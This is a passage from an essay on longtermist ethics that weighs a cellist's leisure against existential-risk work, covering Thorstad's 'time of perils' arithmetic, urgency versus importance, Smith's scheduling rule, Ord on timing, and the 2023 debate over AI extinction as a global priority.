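(One sentence in the paper gives 160v for two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1 per cent, but the formula and Thorstad's table both give 16v.)

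The gain is very large only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterwards is tiny. Thorstad doubts that both will happen. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technology, and later technology will probably be more powerful, so by their own reasoning the risk might rise. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. The later version says only that the main arguments for it are inconclusive.

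Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by becoming more patient and united. Thorstad replies that a country with 5 per cent of the world's population already has a twentieth of humanity to protect, so a united world would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. That isn't nearly enough to lower the risk as far as the hypothesis requires.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that societies should spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. But his model treats consumption as the cause of the risk, while most pessimists fear particular technologies. Safety research can also create dangers, since a device that steers asteroids away from Earth could steer them towards it. Space settlement would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the existential risk from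 all natural causes over the next century at one in ten thousand, and the total risk at one in six. Settlement might not protect against an engineered plague, because a group that could design one to kill everyone on Earth could probably get it to Mars.

Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* (2023) examines whether artificial intelligence could end the danger, a question Thorstad doesn't address. It lists 18 premises for this version of the hypothesis, including that AI will be capable enough to deal with the other existential risks, though it allows that some may be unnecessary. It assigns them no probabilities, but if all 18 were necessary and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be less than 2 per cent.

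### Objections to the model

The model assumes that a cut in this century's risk does nothing for later centuries, but a treaty or a new vaccine might protect people for much longer. Thorstad considers this. Removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth N times v, so five safe centuries are worth 5v. If people could instead cut the risk in every century by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, the value of the future would rise from 4v to about 4.56v, a gain of five-ninths of v. In general, a permanent cut is worth

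[f ÷ (1 − f)] × (v ÷ r)

A permanent 90 per cent cut is therefore worth 45v, and the gain grows without limit as f approaches 1. A permanent 99.5 per cent cut, which would take the risk from 20 to 0.1 per cent, is worth 995v. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that institutions founded now will still be reducing risk in millions of years. But if people could make a cut that large, they would end the time of perils themselves instead of having to survive until it ended. They would be a lot like Pascal's prisoner, who can get his sentence revoked.

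Later centuries may also be worth more than this one, because more people live in them or people live better. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now, a 10 per cent cut in a constant 20 per cent risk is worth 0.5v. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth 4.5v. With squared growth and a constant risk of 2 per cent, the cut is worth 495v, so growth adds most to its value if one is fairly optimistic about survival.

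A constant risk might also be low. The economist Nicholas Stern used an annual extinction risk of 0.1 per cent, or about 9.5 per cent per century, which makes the future worth 9.5v. *Extinction risk and longtermism* mentions Yew-Kwang Ng's suggestion that this figure is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of Stern's annual risk, the future is worth about 100v. So danger can be permanent, as Lewis thought it was, and still be low enough for an absolute cut in it to be very valuable.

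The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell objects that the time of perils hypothesis doesn't have to be probable, since a 1 per cent chance would be enough. Using the figures above, suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the risk falls to 0.1 per cent after this century, and a 99 per cent chance that it stays at 20 per cent. The expected gain from a 10 per cent cut is then 0.01 × 20v + 0.99 × 0.1v, or about 0.3v, which is three times the original gain but not astronomical. If the risk would instead fall to one in a million per century, the same 1 per cent chance makes the gain about 200v.

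*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* takes the objection further, arguing that the probability of a huge future would have to fall in proportion to its size to cancel out its value, and we can't be certain that it does. Thorstad answers in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that the probability of a very strong claim can be very low. The versions that give the highest values need risk to fall at least ten-thousandfold within a few centuries and stay that low, without exception, for perhaps a million or a billion years. He compares this with a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to Christmas carols forever, a prospect nobody gives a 1 per cent chance just because so much would be at stake.

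Yetter-Chappell replied that the carols are far less credible than the time of perils. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, not trying to persuade people who think the probability is negligible. He is right that a hypothesis doesn't have a negligible probability just because the arguments for it are called inconclusive. But his figure of 1 per cent needs support too, especially for the versions of the hypothesis in which later risk is almost zero.

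### Playing while the danger lasts

A might want to defend her Sundays with Lewis's argument and criticise B by appealing to the time of perils, but the two arguments fit different assumptions about how long the danger will last. If the danger is high and permanent, waiting for safety means never playing. But a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth only 0.1v, and B's hospital compares much better with pandemic research. If the danger will be over within a century, A's research could be hundreds of times more valuable, but playing the cello starts to look like the prisoner's card game.

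Thorstad gives an example that fits the cellist's choice. If you had a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend, and could expect a long and happy life afterwards, you should spend a lot on surviving until Monday. If the same daily risk lasted for a year, your chance of surviving would be about 4 in 10³⁶, and you would do better to enjoy the time you had left. The cellist should practise in the second case, but her reason would differ from Lewis's, because he wanted students to value learning even when they could do something about the danger.

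But a permanent danger doesn't justify A in spending her Sundays on the cello. Thorstad points out that if existential risk is high and reducing it matters less, consequentialists may do better to spend their resources on people alive now. So the pessimistic version of the model is a better argument for B's hospital than for the cello.

The tension is also weaker if the danger is temporary, because "temporary" in the model means at least a hundred years. A is forty and won't live to see it end. The value of her work may rise from 0.1v to 20v for the same cut in risk, but she would still be giving up the cello for good. She would be in Adams's position, but with far less power to end the danger. Because she couldn't resume later, whether she must make this sacrifice depends on the limits to what morality can require.

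If she expects the danger to pass within five years, it would be much more reasonable to ask her to stop playing the cello, because she could resume afterwards. But she might still burn out, and in five years she might believe that the next five were the decisive ones. Lewis warned that favourable conditions never come. She could guard against repeated postponement by deciding now to take up the cello again in five years, whether or not humanity is safe by then.

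## How should urgent concerns be weighed against important ones?

Even if A keeps her Sundays, she has to decide what to do first with the hours she gives to good works, and the most important problem isn't always the best one to start on. Next Tuesday's vote on B's hospital, for example, is more urgent than the asteroid due in three hundred years.

Managers often sort their work with a grid named after US president Dwight Eisenhower. The Press Herald traces the grid to a remark attributed to him: "The urgent are not important, and the important are never urgent."

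| | Urgent | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| **Important** | A ferry is sinking offshore with two hundred people aboard | An asteroid will hit the Earth in three hundred years |
| **Less important** | Half-price concert tickets go off sale at midnight | A's sheet music is out of order |

The ferry example shows that the remark can't be literally true, because a smaller concern is sometimes more urgent than a graver one. Someone on the shore should launch a lifeboat before she reads about asteroids, even though an asteroid threatens far more people. Likewise, at two minutes to midnight, A should probably buy the tickets before she opens the astronomy book, because she loses the discount if she waits and the Earth's prospects hardly change in two minutes.

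The grid doesn't settle much between A and B, though, because it doesn't rank the hospital, which is urgent but less important, against extinction, which is more important but perhaps less urgent. It also leaves out how long each job takes. If A always does the urgent jobs first and new ones keep arriving, she may never get to the asteroid.

### The pull of a deadline

People sometimes choose an urgent task even when they gain nothing by it. In *The Mere Urgency Effect*, Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) report five experiments in which people chose between a better-paid task and a worse-paid one with a nearer deadline. In one experiment, described in the Press Herald, 124 people were offered two product-review tasks, one paying three Hershey's Kisses and the other five. When neither task had a deadline, almost everyone chose the five. Another group had ten minutes to finish the three-chocolate task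 and 24 hours for the five-chocolate one, and 31 per cent of them chose the three.

The marketing newsletter Why We Buy reports that 13.3 per cent of people chose three without the deadlines and 31.3 per cent did with them, so most people still chose the better pay. The newsletter is a weak source, but its percentages would fit 8 people out of 60 and 20 out of 64, which add up to the right total. If those counts are right, the deadlines raised the share who chose three by 18 percentage points, give or take about 14.

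According to Government Executive's *'Urgency Bias' Is Killing Your Productivity* (2018), the work took only three minutes, so the deadline was not a real obstacle. Zhu and colleagues also controlled for sensible reasons to prefer the urgent task, such as its being easier or people planning to do the other task afterwards. In one of the other experiments, people chose between 12 and 16 cents, and in another, between gift cards worth $20 and $25. People who felt busy had a stronger preference for the urgent task, and the preference weakened when the researchers reminded people what each task paid.

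Distant deadlines may also discourage people from acting. Medical Xpress (2018) describes a second paper by Zhu, in which a far-off deadline led people to think a task was harder, and so to put it off or give it up. The same tendency would be harmful if the task were preventing an asteroid impact.

The council's deadline is real, even though A might suspect that B cares about the hospital mainly because of it. If B ignores it, the hospital may close, whereas people in the experiments who ignored the nearer deadline lost nothing and got more chocolate. The effect is a good reason for B to ask what each job would achieve before he starts, but he might still choose the hospital. A might also neglect her music for tasks that only seem urgent, since nobody sets her a deadline for learning a Bach suite. Government Executive mentions learning an instrument as the kind of project that people neglect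 in favour of email.

People can also make the opposite mistake. In Wu's (2024) *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, people played a game in which they ordered tasks with different deadlines and point values, knowing they couldn't complete them all. They tended to prioritize the tasks with the most points and neglect the deadlines, so they earned less overall. Players who planned the whole order in advance did nearly as well as possible.

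Wu suggests that her results differ from those of Zhu and colleagues because her tasks varied much more in value, from about 50 to 450 points rather than from three chocolates to five, and because her instructions told players to earn as many points as they could. Someone who has resolved to do as much good as possible has a similar goal. So A may be more likely to overlook a real deadline than to fall for a false one, though nobody has tested this on people who work on existential risk.

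### Dividing by the hours

In Wu's second experiment, some tasks took longer than others, and players did worse again because they gave too little weight to task length. A task that does a lot of good may also delay many others.

Suppose B has to finish a petition and a report. The petition takes 2 hours, and he loses 6 units of value an hour until he finishes it. The report takes 10 hours, and he loses 10 units an hour until he finishes it.

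| Order | Loss on the petition | Loss on the report | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition first | 6 × 2 = 12 | 10 × 12 = 120 | 132 |
| Report first | 6 × 12 = 72 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 172 |

B should do the petition first, even though he loses value faster on the report. Smith's rule, a standard result in scheduling theory, divides each task's loss per hour by the hours it needs and puts the task with the highest result first. The result is 6 ÷ 2 = 3 for the petition and 10 ÷ 10 = 1 for the report.

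The rule works because B only has to consider how each job affects the other. If he starts with the petition, he delays the report by 2 hours, which adds 20 to the total. If he starts with the report, he delays the petition by 10 hours, which adds 60, so the two totals differ by 40. If his list were longer, he could keep swapping neighbouring jobs that were in the wrong order, without delaying any of the others, until no swap helped.

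A small concern can come before a vast one. Suppose each hour of delay loses 10,000 units of value for a pandemic project that takes 1,000 hours, and 60 units for a petition that takes 4. Dividing the hourly loss by the hours needed gives 10 for the project and 15 for the petition, so the petition goes first. Doing the petition first delays the project by 4 hours and loses 40,000 units, while doing the project first would delay the petition by 1,000 hours and lose 60,000.

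However, the rule assumes that each job loses value at a steady rate until someone finishes it. B's leaflets are as useful on Monday as they are today, but useless on Wednesday. He loses nothing yet by waiting, so the rule would put them last, and he could miss the vote. If the leaflets take six hours, he can do other things first, but he has to start at least six hours before the last moment they would be useful.

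### Work that never ends

Smith's rule also assumes that every job ends, but the work of preventing extinction never does. When A completes one study of pandemics, there is another to do. Dividing even an enormous loss per hour by an unlimited number of hours gives zero, so the rule ranks this work below every petition and email. Since more petitions and emails will arrive before she clears the list, she will never start it.

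If she ignored the rule and put the work first, she would never get to anything else on the list, because the work is never done. Putting the work first would then mean doing only the work, and A would have gone from the priority claim to the exclusivity claim without any argument for it.

When work is endless, A has to decide what share of her time to give it. As with the society that divided its money between survival, health and music, she has to compare what her next hour would achieve in each area, and the answer may change as she puts in more hours. B's campaign ends on Tuesday, so putting it first takes only a few days from pandemic research. A cellist who puts off pandemic work until she has finished with Bach would never start it, because music is endless too.

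A can still use Smith's rule on parts of the work that do end, such as a grant application. According to Government Executive, Zhu similarly recommends that managers break a large project into smaller tasks and give each one a deadline. But when Wu let players do tasks in parts and switch between them, their share of the available points was about 8 percentage points lower, and those who switched most tended to earn least. Switching might help a tired researcher, whereas it never helped in Wu's game, but the result is some reason for A to give whole evenings to one thing.

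### Urgent claims

Moral philosophers also use "urgent" in a sense unrelated to time. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) asks how we should compare an action's effects on different people. A subjective standard depends only on how much each person wants what is at stake. Scanlon calls any other standard objective, such as one based on how badly off people would be without it. He thinks that when we use subjective standards to judge how morally urgent people's claims are, the results strongly conflict with our intuitions.

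For example, A would live on porridge for a year to own a better cello, while her neighbour wouldn't give up a week's beer to have an infected tooth treated. Suppose a charity can pay for either the cello or the dentist, but not both. Most people would say that the neighbour has the stronger claim, although A would have it if the charity went by how much each of them wants these things.

Scanlon thinks we appear to use objective criteria in cases like this, but he finds the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular. The reasoning would be circular if, for example, someone said that the tooth is more urgent because health matters more from a moral point of view, and then explained the moral point of view as the one that puts urgent claims first.

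Music seems to rank fairly low on an objective standard of this kind. A child who has never had the chance to hear music might have a serious claim to it, but A already has a cello, and strangers have no duty to buy her a finer one. But she isn't asking strangers for anything when she plays on Sundays. A person can have a weak claim on other people's help with a project and still be free to spend her own time on it, and the permission argument requires only that freedom. Scanlon's sense of urgency matters more when the council is choosing whether to fund the orchestra or the hospital, because both are asking for other people's money.

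A claim can be urgent in this sense long before anyone has to act on it. The people whom the asteroid would kill in three hundred years will need their lives as much as B's patients do, but the people who might deflect it can still wait a week. In the last minutes of the ticket sale, by contrast, A must act now but has almost no claim on anyone. If A tells B that extinction is urgent, she may mean that the victims would have very strong claims, and B may think she means that it is coming soon.

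### When to work on a distant danger

If a danger is decades away, working on it now could easily be less useful than working on it later. In a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord calls this problem nearsightedness. He imagines someone who spends ten years making AI safer. She may learn afterwards that AI wasn't the greatest risk, that she worked on the wrong part of it, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Had she waited, she would have known more about what to do. If this were the only consideration, an hour's work would be worth more the later it was done.

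Ord lists several kinds of work that people should do early. One is working out which problem to tackle, because a movement heading in the wrong direction wastes more the longer it continues. Another is education, since someone who trains at twenty has longer to use her skills than someone who trains at fifty. A third is work that increases how much can be done later. Money invested at a few per cent above inflation doubles in two or three decades, and Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting supporters could lead to a hundred extra hours of work later. He warns that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

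Ord finds it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction has ten times as much value. If both comparisons are with the same later research, an hour of recruiting today is worth more than a hundred hours of specific research today. These are guesses, and he allows that some early research is necessary, for instance to find out whether a risk is credible or to interest other academics in it.

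Some work also has to happen in sequence, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If deflecting the asteroid took ten stages of thirty years each, and each stage depended on the one before, astronomers would have no time to spare even though the impact was three hundred years away. Ord is less certain about this consideration than any of his others, and the business examples he knows of cover only a couple of years.

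So we can't infer how urgent a task is from the date of the danger, and a distant danger doesn't mean that A's evenings are free. If pandemic research would be better done in ten years, she can't store this Sunday's hours until then, but she could spend them learning statistics, or earn money and invest it. Ord's argument affects which kind of work she should do more than whether she may spend an hour on Bach instead.

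The right balance between recruiting people and doing direct research still depends partly on when human-level AI is expected. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, while the median leading researcher gave the same chance by 2050. In 2014 that left 25 to 35 years to recruit and train people. In late 2026 the earlier date is less than fourteen years away, so even on Ord's old figures the balance has shifted somewhat towards direct research.

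Bostrom makes a related argument about scholars in *Superintelligence* (2014). When a mathematician proves a theorem that somebody else would have proved ten years later, her contribution is having the theorem ten years earlier. If the theorem is worth 5 units a year, she has added 50, however many centuries people use it. Bostrom expects that future minds, perhaps artificial ones, could be much better at mathematics and philosophy than we are. He therefore suggests that today's thinkers leave some of the eternal questions to their successors and work on making competent successors more likely, because that work can't wait.

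This is persuasive for a theorem with no practical use, but much less so for a malaria vaccine, because people die during the ten years without it. It also assumes that a good number theorist could help prevent catastrophe. It hardly applies to A's cello playing, because nobody else can spend her Sunday playing for her, whereas somebody in 2100 could make a discovery that she didn't. She might be able to play less now and more at seventy, but she would be sacrificing some of her life rather than getting the same result more efficiently.

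### The statement of May 2023

This bears on a dispute about AI. Lajoie and Sridhar report in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. Its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Calling something *a* priority is weaker than the priority claim, and far weaker than the exclusivity claim.

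Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. The world was still in a pandemic, Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and climate change had very likely already become catastrophic. They thought most signatories believed that runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance nobody could anticipate. Meanwhile, AI was already harming people, and reckless or malicious humans could use it to do great damage long before any system went rogue. Lazar and colleagues considered these other risks as important as extinction and much more urgent.

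They also presented the signatories with a dilemma. If the signatories believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. If they didn't believe it, the danger was less pressing than the others. This resembles B's charge of inconsistency, but it is stronger against industry leaders than against a cellist, because a company that builds powerful AI may be adding to the danger it warns about.

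But the dilemma leaves out people who expect the danger in twenty years and think preparing for it will take fifteen. They can consistently want to start soon while denying that today's systems will kill anyone. Lazar and colleagues mostly judge urgency by how near the harm is. If urgency is instead the value lost by waiting, as A and B have been using the word, a harm can be urgent even when it is distant, and dealing with a present harm can sometimes wait.

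Suppose a safety programme would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills eight billion people by 1 percentage point if it began today, and by 0.9 points if it began in five years. Waiting would then mean eight million more expected deaths, even if the catastrophe were thirty years away. If a law against some present misuse of AI would save 10,000 lives a year, delaying it by five years would mean only 50,000 more deaths.

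The comparison depends heavily on these invented figures. One percentage point is a thousand times the reduction that Greaves and MacAskill cautiously expect from $1 billion of spending. For a programme of that size, waiting would lead to 8,000 more deaths, and the law would be more urgent if we count only people alive now. Because of nearsightedness, waiting could even save lives. If researchers who began in five years understood the problem better and lowered the risk by 1.1 points, waiting would save eight million lives. Neither the signatories nor Lazar and colleagues estimated the effect of a delay.

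Lazar and colleagues' claim that other AI risks are as important as extinction also needs more support. Anyone who accepts Parfit's comparison will think extinction is far worse than inequality or present forms of bias. Lazar and colleagues could answer that AI might help governments and companies permanently destroy freedom, but that may itself count as an existential catastrophe.

They are closer to Ord on what to do next than one might expect. They want institutions that reduce the existing risks of AI and better prepare people for new ones, and they accept precautions against dangers that haven't yet appeared. They ask why anyone would trust us to handle future risks if we won't do the hard work on present ones. In Ord's terms, this is a case for early self-improvement and for building resources that will be useful against any danger.

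The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. He is responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI poses risks today. He thinks a responsible community should care about both kinds of risk. One of his examples is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual chance at about 1 in 100.

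If the acceptable risk had to fall in strict proportion as the number of lives at stake rose, we could ignore a danger to eight billion people only if its probability were below about one in a hundred trillion. Almost any story about the end of the world might be too likely to ignore by that standard. Price instead proposes a crude upper limit on acceptable risk based on commercial flying, about one serious accident in ten million flights. He responds to the worry that tiny probabilities would then forbid nearly everything by saying that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

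Price's principle is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore the danger, but Lazar and colleagues wanted the danger to be part of the conversation without dominating it. A risk can be far above Price's threshold and still be one that people should work on next year. The *Challenger* engineers had to speak up immediately because the launch was the next day, but Price himself says that AI with human-level abilities across a wide range of tasks isn't launching tomorrow.

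He was writing in 2024, and Lazar and colleagues a year earlier. AI has advanced very quickly since then, so in late 2026 nobody can simply adopt their assumption that runaway AI is some way off. Having less time to prepare makes it riskier to wait until the danger is easier to see. But more capable systems are more useful to the reckless and malicious people who Lazar and colleagues feared would do harm first. Progress in AI therefore makes both kinds of work more urgent and doesn't by itself determine how to divide effort between them.
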